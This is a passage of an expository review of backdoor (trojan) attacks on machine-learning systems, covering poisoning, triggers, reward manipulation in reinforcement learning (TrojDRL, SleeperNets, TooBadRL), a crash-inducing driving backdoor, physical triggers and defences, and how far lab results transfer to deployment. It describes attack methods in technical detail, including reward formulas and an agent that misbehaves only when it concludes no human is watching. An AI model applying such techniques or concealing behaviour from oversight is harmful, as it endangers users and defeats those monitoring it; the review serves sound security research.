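# Backdoor attacks on language models, robots, vehicles and security software: how far laboratory results carry over to deployed systems

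## What a backdoor is, and what must happen for one to work in a deployed system

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model and that appears only when a chosen signal, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the model works as usual, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A trigger can be an object, a phrase, an event or a condition. What the model does in response is called the payload. Payloads range from a wrong label on a photograph to a command that an AI agent runs on someone's computer.

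Suppose a company trains a model to recognise road signs from 10,000 labelled photographs. An attacker with access to the photographs picks 100 stop signs, pastes a small coloured square onto each, and changes their labels to "speed limit". Planting altered examples in this way is called poisoning. Here the poison count is 100 and the poisoning rate is 1%. After training, the company tests the model on new photographs without the square, and the model gets 97% of them right. This is its clean performance, and it is about what the company would have got without the attack. The attacker then tests the model on 500 new pictures of stop signs with the square added, and the model labels 450 of them "speed limit". The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears, is therefore 90%. These numbers are invented, but the method is that of BadNets, a 2017 attack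 on image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes BadNets as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

Clean performance matters to the attacker as much as ASR does. If it had dropped to 60%, the company would have thrown the model away. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the trigger also has to be rare in normal use. Users would soon become suspicious of a model that misread every sign with a bit of graffiti on it.

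### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. The attacker finds a weakness that training happened to leave. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, distinguishes adversarial examples from trojans by timing. An attacker finds an adversarial example after training, but puts a trojan in during training. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a sticker makes a network misread a sign, for example, the cause could be either one. Models can also learn trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans.

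Vassilev and colleagues note that, for classifiers and other predictive models, backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. Control of the training code can substitute for control of the training data. The attacker therefore has to intervene twice, perhaps months or years apart. In return, the attacker can choose the payload and use a trigger that works on many different inputs.

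In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and it can happen even if nobody has tampered with the model's weights. The distinction between prompt injection and backdoors is less clear for agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. Reese and colleagues list among agent backdoors some attacks that plant malicious records in an agent's memory or in a database it searches. These attacks don't change the weights, so they are closer to prompt injection under the definition above.

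A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs on the victim's machine. Reese and colleagues mention such models in a public repository, and none of them relied on a hidden trigger. A scanner can look for malicious code in a file, but it is much less useful against a backdoor, which usually consists only of slightly different values among the model's millions or billions of numbers.

### How models learn, and where an attacker gets in

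A classifier sorts inputs into categories. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that are adjusted during training. Training works through labelled examples and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the labels. It has no means of distinguishing honest labels from malicious ones. In the road-sign example, treating the square as proof of a speed limit lowers the loss on 100 photographs without raising it on the other 9,900, so the model learns the backdoor in the same way that it learns everything else.

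A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (for a driving agent, perhaps a camera image and the car's speed) and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is just a number. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, $\pi$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)],$$

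where $\tau$ is a whole run of states and actions under that policy and $R(\tau)$ is the reward that the agent collects along the way.

Here there are no labels to falsify, so the attacker works on the environment and the reward. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, give the example of a malicious insider who changes a driving agent's rewards so that it learns to disregard stop signs whenever a certain sticker is nearby. They write the state with the trigger in it as

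$$\tilde{s}=(1-m)\circ s+m\circ\Delta,$$

where $s$ is the original state, $\Delta$ holds the content of the trigger, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $\circ$ means multiplying position by position. Where the mask is 0 the agent receives the true scene, and where it is 1 it receives the trigger. During training the attacker slips such states in among the ordinary ones and rewards the unsafe action when they appear.

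The result is harder to spot than a wrong label, because in many situations no single action is the correct one. A car, for example, may slow down for many reasons. The trigger can also be made up of things that belong in the environment. Vyas and colleagues concentrate on these in-distribution triggers, which are combinations that hardly ever occur by themselves but that the attacker can bring about, such as an odd arrangement of traffic lights and road markings.

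Language models go through more stages, often with more parties involved. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it collected from the web. Post-training turns the result into an assistant or an agent. In the pipeline that Vassilev and colleagues use as their illustration, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on a smaller set of exemplary answers. People then compare answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Another company may fine-tune the finished model again for its own business and connect it to documents and tools.

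An attacker can enter this process in several places:

- The data. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy one of the domains on the list and change what it serves. Developers also gather example answers and preference judgements from large numbers of people, any of whom could be dishonest. Sometimes the attacker can alter an example but not its label; these clean-label attacks are more realistic, and they typically need more poisoned examples.
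- The reward or the simulator. This usually takes an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access.
- The training process. Vassilev and colleagues include here the source code of the learning algorithm, its random number generator and the third-party libraries that it depends on. A customer who pays a cloud company to do the training has to trust all of them.
- The finished weights. An attacker can modify a trained model and offer it for download, or break into the platform that hosts someone else's. Reese and colleagues add changes to the model's architecture, the layout of its computations, which need no poisoned data at all.

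Which of these routes an attacker can use in a given study depends on the study's threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, control and want. These assumptions often favour the attacker. For instance, *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is organised around training-time white-box attacks, and NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the training data and the model's design. Researchers have good reason to assume this much when they want to test how a system holds up in the worst case, but a study that gives the attacker the training set cannot show how likely a real attacker is to get hold of it.

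### Five conditions for harm

For a backdoor to do damage in a deployed system, five things have to happen.

1. Entry: the poisoned data or altered weights get into the model that somebody will really use. Filters may drop the data, or the victim may download a different model.
2. Learning: the model comes to connect the trigger with the payload. A handful of poisoned examples may be too few, or the trigger too faint.
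3. Survival: the backdoor lasts through whatever happens next. A developer may fine-tune the model on clean data, train it to refuse harmful requests, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or replace it with a new version.
4. Delivery: the trigger reaches the model in service. A sticker has to be in view of the camera, large enough and well enough lit. A phrase has to get past input filters and into the text that the model reads. Some triggers need no delivery, such as a date, or a condition that an agent infers for itself; Reese and colleagues describe an agent that acts maliciously only when it concludes that no human is watching.
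5. Effect: the surrounding system lets the payload through. A harmful sentence in a chat window does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas some applications execute a model's output as a command with no human in between. An emergency brake, a permission check or a person who has to press "confirm" can each stop a payload that has otherwise worked perfectly. This is why Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing the application around that assumption.

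The chance that all five happen is a product:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(E)\,P(L\mid E)\,P(S\mid E,L)\,P(D\mid E,L,S)\,P(F\mid E,L,S,D),$$

with $E$ for entry, $L$ for learning, $S$ for survival, $D$ for delivery and $F$ for effect. The vertical bar means "given that". The formula does not assume that the conditions are independent, provided that each probability is the one that holds once the earlier conditions have come true. That proviso matters in practice, because a competent attacker plans ahead. Somebody who expects the victim to fine-tune the model will choose a backdoor that tends to survive fine-tuning.

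Here is an example with invented numbers. Say the poison has a 20% chance of getting in, the laboratory ASR is 90%, the backdoor has an even chance of surviving, the trigger has an even chance of reaching the model, and the surrounding system lets the payload through 40% of the time. Then

$$0.2\times0.9\times0.5\times0.5\times0.4=0.018,$$

and a 90% success rate in the laboratory has become 1.8% in the field. (Using the ASR for the learning term is a slight cheat, since it mixes up whether the model has learned the backdoor with how reliably the backdoor fires. It will do for an illustration.)

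Raising the ASR from 90% to 100% only moves the result from 1.8% to 2%. If the ASR stays at 90% but the victim downloads a model that the attacker has already modified, entry is certain and the result is 9%. If the application also executes whatever the model produces, the result is 22.5%. On these made-up figures, the attacker's access and the freedom that the system gives the model matter far more than another few points of ASR.

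Repeated attempts raise the chance of harm, by an amount that depends on what the attacker can repeat. If an attacker targets 50 unconnected companies, each with its own model and the same 1.8% risk, the chance that at least one suffers harm is $1-(1-0.018)^{50}$, or about 60%. Repeated attempts on a single company add less, because entry, learning and survival are more or less settled once the model is in service, and only delivery and effect can turn out differently each time. With the numbers above, ten attempts on one model give roughly an 8% chance of harm, and further attempts cannot raise it above $0.2\times0.9\times0.5=9\%$. A widely used base model falls somewhere in between, since one successful entry can carry over into many applications. Because language models may answer the same prompt differently each time, researchers sometimes report Pass@k, the share of test prompts on which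 at least one of k attempts produces the payload. Pass@k is generally higher than the single-attempt rate, so the two should not be compared directly.

The product also leaves out how bad the harm is, so it can be 1.8% both for a chatbot writing a rude sentence and for a car running a stop sign.

### Toy settings and deployed systems

A toy environment is a small, fully known setting in which controlled experiments are easy to run, such as an Atari game or a grid world, where an agent moves around a board of squares. Vyas and colleagues use one of each. A toy experiment fixes four of the five conditions in the attacker's favour and measures the remaining one, learning. The researchers insert the poison themselves, test the model as soon as training ends, write the trigger directly into the agent's observations, and let every action take effect because nothing around the agent can stop it.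 This isolates learning and makes the experiment easy to repeat, but the resulting ASR estimates only one factor in the product.

A deployed system is a model in real use together with the software, hardware, filters and people around it. Any of the five can fail there for reasons no experimenter chose, and the system's operators may not know which safeguard stopped an attack.

Most of the interesting research falls between these two, and it is hard to rank by realism because a study can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. Researchers who drive a real car past a real sticker have tested delivery realistically, but if they also trained the car's model on their own poisoned data, entry is as artificial as in any grid world. Even an experiment on a language model with billions of parameters is still a toy setting for four of the five conditions if the researchers fine-tuned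 the model on their own poisoned data, typed in the trigger by hand and counted the bad answers.

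## Experiments on agents in games and grid worlds

*The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an open-source tool for building backdoored models. It includes about the simplest way to train a backdoor into a reinforcement-learning agent, which is to alter the agent's observations and rewards. An agent learns Atari Boxing from a short list of numbers, such as the clock, the scores and the positions of the two boxers. Ten copies of the game run side by side, eight of them normal. In the other two, the software adds 100 to every number (wrapping round at 256) and multiplies every reward by −1, so landing a punch brings a penalty as large as the usual reward. The agent therefore has two tasks to learn, boxing well on ordinary numbers and boxing badly on shifted ones, and the training algorithm treats them alike.

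*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) trained Boxing agents with the same eight-to-two split. The agents' average reward was 52 in clean games. In triggered games, it was −66 for an agent that read the game's memory and −60 for one that read the screen.

### TrojDRL and BackdooRL

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) succeeded by poisoning only one observation in 4,000, a much smaller share than two games in ten. Kiourti and colleagues describe their attack, which appeared as a preprint and then at a conference in 2020, as the first training-time backdoor for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy. The trigger is a 3×3 patch in the top-left corner of the latest frame, so the mask $m$ in the earlier formula for a triggered state is 1 on that patch and 0 everywhere else. The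 patch's nine pixels take a shade that stands out from the background, and the rest of what the agent receives is unchanged.

In a triggered state the attacker pays +1 if the agent takes a chosen target action and −1 if it takes any other. The penalty matters because of how the training algorithm, a type called actor-critic, assigns credit. It estimates a value $V(s)$, the total reward to expect from state $s$, and strengthens an action only if the action does better than that. The margin is the advantage,

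$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If every action in a triggered state earned +1, $V$ would rise to match and no action would have an advantage.

Kiourti and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. The strong attacker runs the training on a customer's behalf and can override the agent's actions, forcing the target action in half of the triggered states and some other action in the rest. The weak attacker supplies only the training environment, so it has to wait for the agent to try the target action on its own. Later work on attacks through simulators has taken the weak attacker's approach further.

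On six Atari games, agents with a targeted backdoor took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was on the screen and played normally without it. Poisoning 20,000 states out of 80 million could be enough for these attacks. Kiourti and colleagues also measured how long the trigger had to stay on to do damage. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out tiles, a backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 consecutive triggered states, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent. Twenty states is roughly the time between two hits of the ball, so a single triggered frame would probably have done the agent very little harm.

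BackdooRL, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, attacks agents that compete against each other. The trigger is something the opponent does, rather than a mark on the screen. Vyas and colleagues report that the attack cut the victim's win rate from 37% to 17%. An attacker can deliver the trigger by playing against the victim, with no access to its sensors. However, the attack requires more control during training. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, list full control of the training procedure among BackdooRL's requirements.

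### Why a fixed reward can fail, and the SleeperNets repair

Rathbun and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether TrojDRL's fixed rewards would work outside Atari. They used two very small invented environments to show that no fixed reward, however large, works everywhere. Both examples depend on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

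In the first environment, the target action pays $+c$ and nothing afterwards. The other action costs $c$ now, but it leads to a state where the agent can collect $+c$ at every later step. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the target action is worth 1 and refusing it is worth $-1+0.9+0.81+\dots=8$, so the agent learns to refuse. Multiplying $c$ by ten multiplies both sides by ten and changes nothing. Rathbun and colleagues put the point at which refusal wins at $\gamma>1/2$. (Their sum leaves the first of the later rewards undiscounted. Discounting it gives 2/3, which makes little difference in practice: the TrojAI Boxing agent, for example, trained with $\gamma=0.99$.)

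In the second environment, the attack spoils normal behaviour. A fast route and a slow route lead to the same prize $c$, and the slow one passes through one more state. If each state has a probability $\beta$ of carrying the trigger and its bonus of $c$, the slow route is better whenever $\gamma>1-\beta$. At a poisoning rate of 5% and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent learns to take the slow route, and its owner may notice. At TrojDRL's rate of 0.025%, $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.99975, so this failure mainly affects attackers who poison a lot or use bonuses far above the game's own rewards.

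SleeperNets repairs both faults by adjusting the reward to the agent's own value estimates. In a triggered state the attacker pays

$$r'=\mathbb{1}[a=a^+]-\gamma V(s'),$$

where $a^+$ is the target action, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The agent will later collect rewards worth $\gamma V(s')$ as seen from now. Adding these to $r'$ leaves exactly 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. Suppose that refusing leads to a state worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The attacker then pays −9 for refusing, the agent earns back 9 later, and the total is 0. However good the future is after refusing, the target action wins.

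A second adjustment to the reward protects normal behaviour. On the step before a triggered state, the attacker subtracts that state's discounted value from the reward and adds the discounted value of the same state without the trigger. Reaching either state is then worth the same, so the agent has no reason to seek out or avoid triggers. Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in the poisoned training if and only if it always takes the target action in triggered states and is optimal for the original task in clean ones.

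That guarantee is about optimal policies, so it applies to a real agent only as far as training gets close to the optimum. It also assumes that triggered observations never occur in the normal environment and that each corresponds to one clean observation, though Rathbun and colleagues say that attacks can still succeed if triggered states are merely rare. The attacker must also know $V$, which can only be estimated. SleeperNets does this by waiting until an episode has ended, choosing a random share of its steps to poison, and adding up the discounted rewards that followed each one. It needs the same access as TrojDRL, a foothold on the machine where the agent trains, but the attacker edits the record of a finished episode instead of making decisions at each step while it runs.

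Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets in six environments with TrojDRL and BadRL, a 2023 attack that chooses the states where the target action does the most damage. The table gives each attack's success rate (ASR) and the share of an unpoisoned agent's return that the SleeperNets agent achieved without the trigger.

| Environment | Largest share poisoned | SleeperNets ASR | TrojDRL ASR | BadRL ASR | Normal return kept |
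|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Car Racing (video game) | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% |
| Highway Merge (simulated driving) | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Safety Car (simulated robot) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% |
| Trade BTC (bitcoin trading) | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% |

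The row of 100s makes SleeperNets look a little better than it is. Each figure averages three training runs at the best settings tried. In Car Racing, SleeperNets succeeded only 22–23% of the time with the value adjustment switched off and 97–100% with it fully on, which is good evidence that the adjustment causes the attack's success there. In Highway Merge with a small bonus, even the full adjustment gave 33.5%, and the spread implies that about one run in three succeeded. Rathbun and colleagues also weakened the rival attacks, removing TrojDRL's power to override actions and BadRL's optimised triggers so that all three attackers had similar access. The adjusted rewards can also grow very large, and a victim who scans for outliers might spot them.

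### Triggers that belong in the game

A defender can search for triggers that look out of place, such as a white patch in the corner of an Atari screen. To avoid this weakness, Ashcraft and Karra proposed in-distribution triggers, which are patterns that the unmodified environment can produce.

Ashcraft and Karra's example is a grid world called LavaWorld, where the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A "river" of lava with one gap crosses the board. The board also has an extra line of three lava squares, and the positions of both vary. When the line meets the river to form a cross or a T, the attacker rewards the agent only for walking into one of the lava squares in that pattern. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and walked to the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. Ashcraft and Karra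 guessed that such triggers would be harder to detect because most detection methods look for anomalies, but they didn't test this.

The following year brought a defence with a proof. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considered a user who has downloaded a policy and cannot afford to retrain it. Their method leaves the policy alone and cleans its input. The user collects observations from a clean environment and finds the directions $u_1,\dots,u_D$ along which they vary, in order from most to least. The first $d$ directions span the "safe subspace" $E$, and the rest span its complement $E^\perp$. Before each observation $s$ reaches the policy, the defence projects it onto $E$:

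$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_iu_i^{\top}s.$$

Write $t$ for the change that a trigger makes to the observation. Projection is linear, so

$$\mathrm{Proj}_E(s+t)=\mathrm{Proj}_E(s)+\mathrm{Proj}_E(t),$$

and if $t$ lies entirely in $E^\perp$ the last term is zero. The policy then receives just what it would have received with no trigger at all. Bharti and colleagues call the condition on $t$ the subspace trigger assumption. Some attack research has adopted it too: in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), the attacker places triggers in $E^\perp$ by definition.

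Vyas and colleagues built a trigger that breaks the assumption. They trained a Breakout agent with TrojDRL's strong targeted attack, but used a missing tile in the wall at the top of the screen as the trigger instead of the white patch. The projection removed the white patch, and the agent given that patch recovered fully. The agent given the missing tile did not, even when the defence used more clean samples or more dimensions (up to 28,000), although it improved slightly beyond 25,000 dimensions. The defence also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

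The reason is that $E$ is built from what varies in clean play. Little changes in the top-left corner, so a patch there falls in $E^\perp$. Tiles disappear throughout every game, so a defence that erased missing tiles would also erase much of what normally happens in Breakout. Vyas and colleagues chose a gap that the game's mechanics would never in practice produce, but $E$ does not exclude it, because $E$ contains every weighted sum of those variations, including arrangements that no game reaches. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers triggers in $E^\perp$, whereas the missing tile is largely in $E$. A user, however, cannot tell which kind of trigger an attacker has chosen. SleeperNets' guarantee to the attacker has a similar limit, since it assumes triggers that never occur in normal play.

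Vyas and colleagues then examined neuron activations, training one clean and one backdoored agent in LavaWorld with the lava cross as the trigger. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 trigger-free episodes. In the backdoored agent, some of the policy network's 256 neurons responded differently to the cross than to the goal. To build a detector that needs no knowledge of the trigger, they recorded activations over 10,000 clean episodes and set a normal range for each neuron, for instance between its 2nd and 98th percentiles. The detector flags an episode if too many activations fall outside their ranges. The best version caught 92% of triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered episodes caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94.

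There are two reasons to discount that score. First, it is the best result across nine sets of ranges and 80 alarm thresholds, and picking the best required triggered episodes, which a real defender doesn't have. Second, it depends on triggers being common, since an F1 of 0.94 at those error rates implies that about half the episodes contained the trigger. If only one in 1,000 did, a detector with the same error rates would raise about 30 false alarms for each real one, which could be too many for a car that hands control to a human at every alarm.

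*PolicyGuard* (2026) and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) propose further defences, both of which operate while the agent is running. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the safe subspace to agents that help control mobile networks, cleaning their measurements without retraining the agents. A trigger made of ordinary-looking network measurements would be difficult for this defence in the same way that the missing tile was for the original.

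### Optimised triggers

The attacks described so far used hand-picked triggers, but *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chooses its trigger automatically. The attack lets the agent train normally until a statistical test indicates that it has stopped improving. It then uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to find the input that most influences the agent's actions, and searches for the value of that input that pushes the agent furthest towards the target action. Only after this does the attacker start poisoning the training, by altering observations, giving a large reward for the target action and sometimes forcing the agent to take it.

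The nine test tasks run from balancing a pole on a cart to making simulated robots hop and run. Several involve continuous control, where the agent sets a quantity such as a torque instead of pressing one of a few buttons. Kiourti and colleagues had named this as their next step in 2019, expecting that all existing defences would fail there. With the learning algorithm PPO, TooBadRL's ASR ranged from 86.6% to 100% across the nine tasks. With an older algorithm, A2C, it ranged from 53.7% to 74.3%. (The paper's introduction gives higher success rates for some tasks, such as 0.9994 for the Acrobot pendulum, but these are scores that combine ASR with normal performance. The main results give an ASR of 94.8% for Acrobot.)

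On the four tasks where Li and colleagues varied the trigger, the combined score fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.16 and 0.29 when they chose the trigger's value at random. Weak results from a hand-picked trigger may therefore understate what a careful attacker could do. Bharti and colleagues' projection lowered the combined score by less than 6% on the same tasks, which makes sense because it is unlikely to delete an input that strongly influences the agent's actions.

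Li and colleagues describe their threat model as realistic, with an attacker who has only partial influence over the training environment and doesn't know the network's structure. This is hard to reconcile with their method, which searches for the best trigger value by computing gradients through the agent's policy network and so requires access to that network during training.

### Which conditions these experiments test

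Like toy experiments in general, these attack studies measure learning and assume entry and survival. They test delivery only in part. Rathbun and colleagues computed ASR by writing the trigger into every observation of a recorded episode, and some of their triggers could hardly arise in any other way. The Safety Car trigger makes the robot's distance sensors report four vases around it in a world that contains one, and the Trade BTC trigger is an extra yes-or-no input that real market data would not include. LavaWorld is closer to real delivery because the cross is part of the map and the agent has to come near enough to see it. The missing-tile experiment tests whether a trigger gets past an input filter. Li and colleagues also added noise while optimising the trigger's value, to imitate imprecise sensors. Small errors weakened the attack only slightly, but at the highest noise level the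 combined score fell to about 0.2 or below in several tasks.

The effect of a triggered backdoor depends mostly on the game's rules. In Breakout, it took about 20 triggered states in a row to make the agent lose a life, which is a real consequence within the game. In the trading task, Rathbun and colleagues point out that the agent can correct a bad trade the next day. An attack success rate of 100% there means that the agent reliably makes the bad trade, but it doesn't measure how much money the victim loses.

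### The arguments for leaving toy settings, and for staying

Researchers in this field usually justify their work by pointing to bigger systems. Their examples show that an attack on such systems would matter, but not that it would work. Rathbun and colleagues open with self-driving vehicles, warehouse robots, stock trading, space traffic and the use of reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models. Vyas and colleagues mention driving, healthcare and network protection, and did their work for a UK defence project on autonomous cyber defence. They plan to try neuron activations on "different algorithms and settings". Kiourti and colleagues advise caution about reinforcement learning in any safety-critical application where the training process is not secure.

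In these experiments, an attack's success depends heavily on the environment and the learning algorithm, so an Atari result is a poor basis for predicting what will happen in a car. Rathbun and colleagues replicated earlier attacks on Breakout and Q*bert and found both games "highly susceptible to backdoor poisoning attacks", so they focused mostly on the other four environments. All three attacks score above 99% on Breakout, but on Highway Merge they score 100%, 57.2% and 0.2%. TooBadRL's results depend even more on the learning algorithm than on the task. Moving from PPO to A2C lowers its attack success rate by at least 24 percentage points on every task, while the gap between the best and worst tasks under any one algorithm is at most 21 points. A prediction based on Atari could overestimate or underestimate the risk, since a harder environment may stop a crude attack but not a better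 one. Work on attacks has already moved beyond games, and Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), extends to network defence agents.

Toy settings are useful partly because researchers can train many agents quickly. Kiourti and colleagues completed a training run in about 2.4 hours. Li and colleagues compared six attacks on nine tasks with three algorithms and report averages over ten runs, which comes to 1,620 trained agents if every run started afresh. Doing the same with cars would be impractical. Large collections of models also allow proper tests of detectors, and TrojAI's grid-world rounds supplied 300 LavaWorld models for this. Vyas and colleagues object that a detector that has to learn from hundreds of agents is no use to the owner of a self-driving car, who cannot train that many. This is a fair objection to the detector,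 but not to using the models to compare detectors.

In toy settings, researchers also know which training examples are poisoned. Kiourti and colleagues tested a defence that sorts a network's internal activations into clusters, in the hope that the poisoned examples will form their own cluster. With two clusters the defence failed, even when a tenth of the training examples carried the trigger. With three clusters the poisoned examples did separate, but the researchers recognised this only because they knew which examples they had poisoned. Someone defending a deployed system could not have told which cluster, if any, was poisoned.

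How far a toy result carries over also depends on the claim. One trigger that gets past a defence, a missing tile in the Atari game Breakout, is enough to refute the claim that the defence stops every trigger. Two invented environments with a handful of states are enough to show that fixed rewards cannot always work. Testing on a real robot would not make either conclusion firmer. But showing that an attack will succeed against a particular kind of deployed system requires testing that system, or something much closer to it than Breakout.

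## Tests on driving systems, from simulators to real cars

Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, built a backdoor that is triggered by how another car drives. The attacker drives near the victim and performs a short manoeuvre, such as pulling in ahead, holding a steady speed and then moving out again while slowing down. The victim's driving policy then takes actions intended to cause a crash.

The trigger combines a sequence of driving commands with conditions on the attacker's speed and position relative to the victim. The pattern takes four or five time steps, so no single snapshot of the traffic contains it. Other simulated cars sometimes drove in much the same way without setting off the backdoor, because they were in the wrong place relative to the victim.

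The experiments used a modified version of highway-env, a simple traffic simulator in which the other cars follow standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. (Highway Merge, the driving task in the SleeperNets experiments, is similarly simple.) The agent has no camera. It receives the position, speed and heading of its own car and of up to six vehicles ahead, and chooses to go left, go right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Its normal reward favours speed and a safe gap and penalises crashes. For a limited time after the trigger, the attacker replaces that reward with

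$$r^a=w_c\,c+w_h\,\frac{60-d}{60},$$

where $c$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres (capped at 60), and the two weights are positive. The agent therefore earns more the closer it gets, and most of all for hitting something. Yu and Liu assume that the victim has outsourced the training, which gives the attacker control of all of it. Each training episode had a 30% chance of including the attacker's car.

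Yu and Liu compared three agents: one with a memory of earlier time steps, one with an attention mechanism that weights the surrounding vehicles, and one with both. They counted an attack as successful if the car crashed within a set time after the trigger.

| Scenario | ASR, memory only | ASR, attention only | ASR, both | Average time to crash, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, first manoeuvre | 39% | 4% | 100% | 2.6 s |
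| Highway, second manoeuvre | 33% | 5% | 100% | 2.3 s |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 64% | 0% | 100% | 4.4 s |
| Roundabout | 79% | 31% | 98.5% | 1.8 s |

The agent with both mechanisms was the best driver overall and also the easiest to backdoor, since recognising the trigger requires following traffic over time. Poisoning changed its average reward in clean traffic by at most 3.1%. In the roundabout, some of the attention-only agent's 31% attack success rate is probably ordinary bad driving, because it crashed in 36% of runs there with no attacker present. Even the best unpoisoned agent crashed in 20% of roundabout runs, far too often for a company to put it on the road.

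These success rates count crashes, which are closer to real harm than wrong actions are. But the trigger was easy to deliver, because the simulator chose a car already in the right place with room to manoeuvre and took control of it. The simulator also gave the agent exact positions and speeds. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, and some of the trigger's speed conditions span only one metre per second.

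### Physical triggers and cameras

Early work on cameras established what a physical trigger needs, though it is now mostly of historical interest. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a sign detector on a US dataset of 8,612 images, after pasting a picture of a sticker about the size of a Post-it note onto some of the signs. The three stickers they tried caused the detector to label stop signs as speed limits in 90.3%, 93.7% and 94.2% of test images. Average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the normal detector's 90.0%. But training with one of the stickers cut accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer might have noticed by checking each type of sign separately.

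Software added those stickers to the images and scaled them to the size of the sign, but could not tilt them to match its angle. The physical test used one stop sign near the researchers' office, with a yellow Post-it note on it. In a photograph, the detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a real sticker can work, but not how often it would work at different distances, at different angles or in different light.

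Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survived when they retrained the network's last layers on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that had never been backdoored. Part of the backdoor survived, but only as a general loss of accuracy on those images. When the attackers amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on images with the trigger and 68.3% on clean images.

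For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested physical triggers on face recognition rather than driving. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, 2,670 of them with one of seven everyday objects such as sunglasses, a bandana or a dot sticker. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects gave attack success rates of 98–100% on one common network and at least 81% on the other two. Earrings gave only 69% on the first network because of their position. The network relies on the middle of the face, and sunglasses and bandanas also worked less well (81% and 72%) when the researchers moved them away from the middle.

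Wenger and colleagues then blurred, compressed and added noise to the test photographs. The sunglasses and bandana still triggered the backdoor, even when the image quality was low enough to reduce the network's normal accuracy. They also found that an attacker could train with digitally added sunglasses and later trigger the backdoor with a real pair, which makes poisoning much easier. But most of these photographs are well-lit portraits in which the face fills much of the frame, whereas a road sign first appears to a car's camera as a few pixels and grows as the car approaches.

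Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks which train on a trigger with one fixed appearance and position become far less effective when either one changes. This is less encouraging for attackers than what Wenger and colleagues found, but the two findings are compatible. Wenger and colleagues photographed their objects in many settings, and randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the training images, so their networks learned many versions of the trigger. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, add that digital attacks also carry over badly because many digital triggers have no counterpart in the real world, so they use triggers that correspond to real objects.

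### Lane detection on real vehicles

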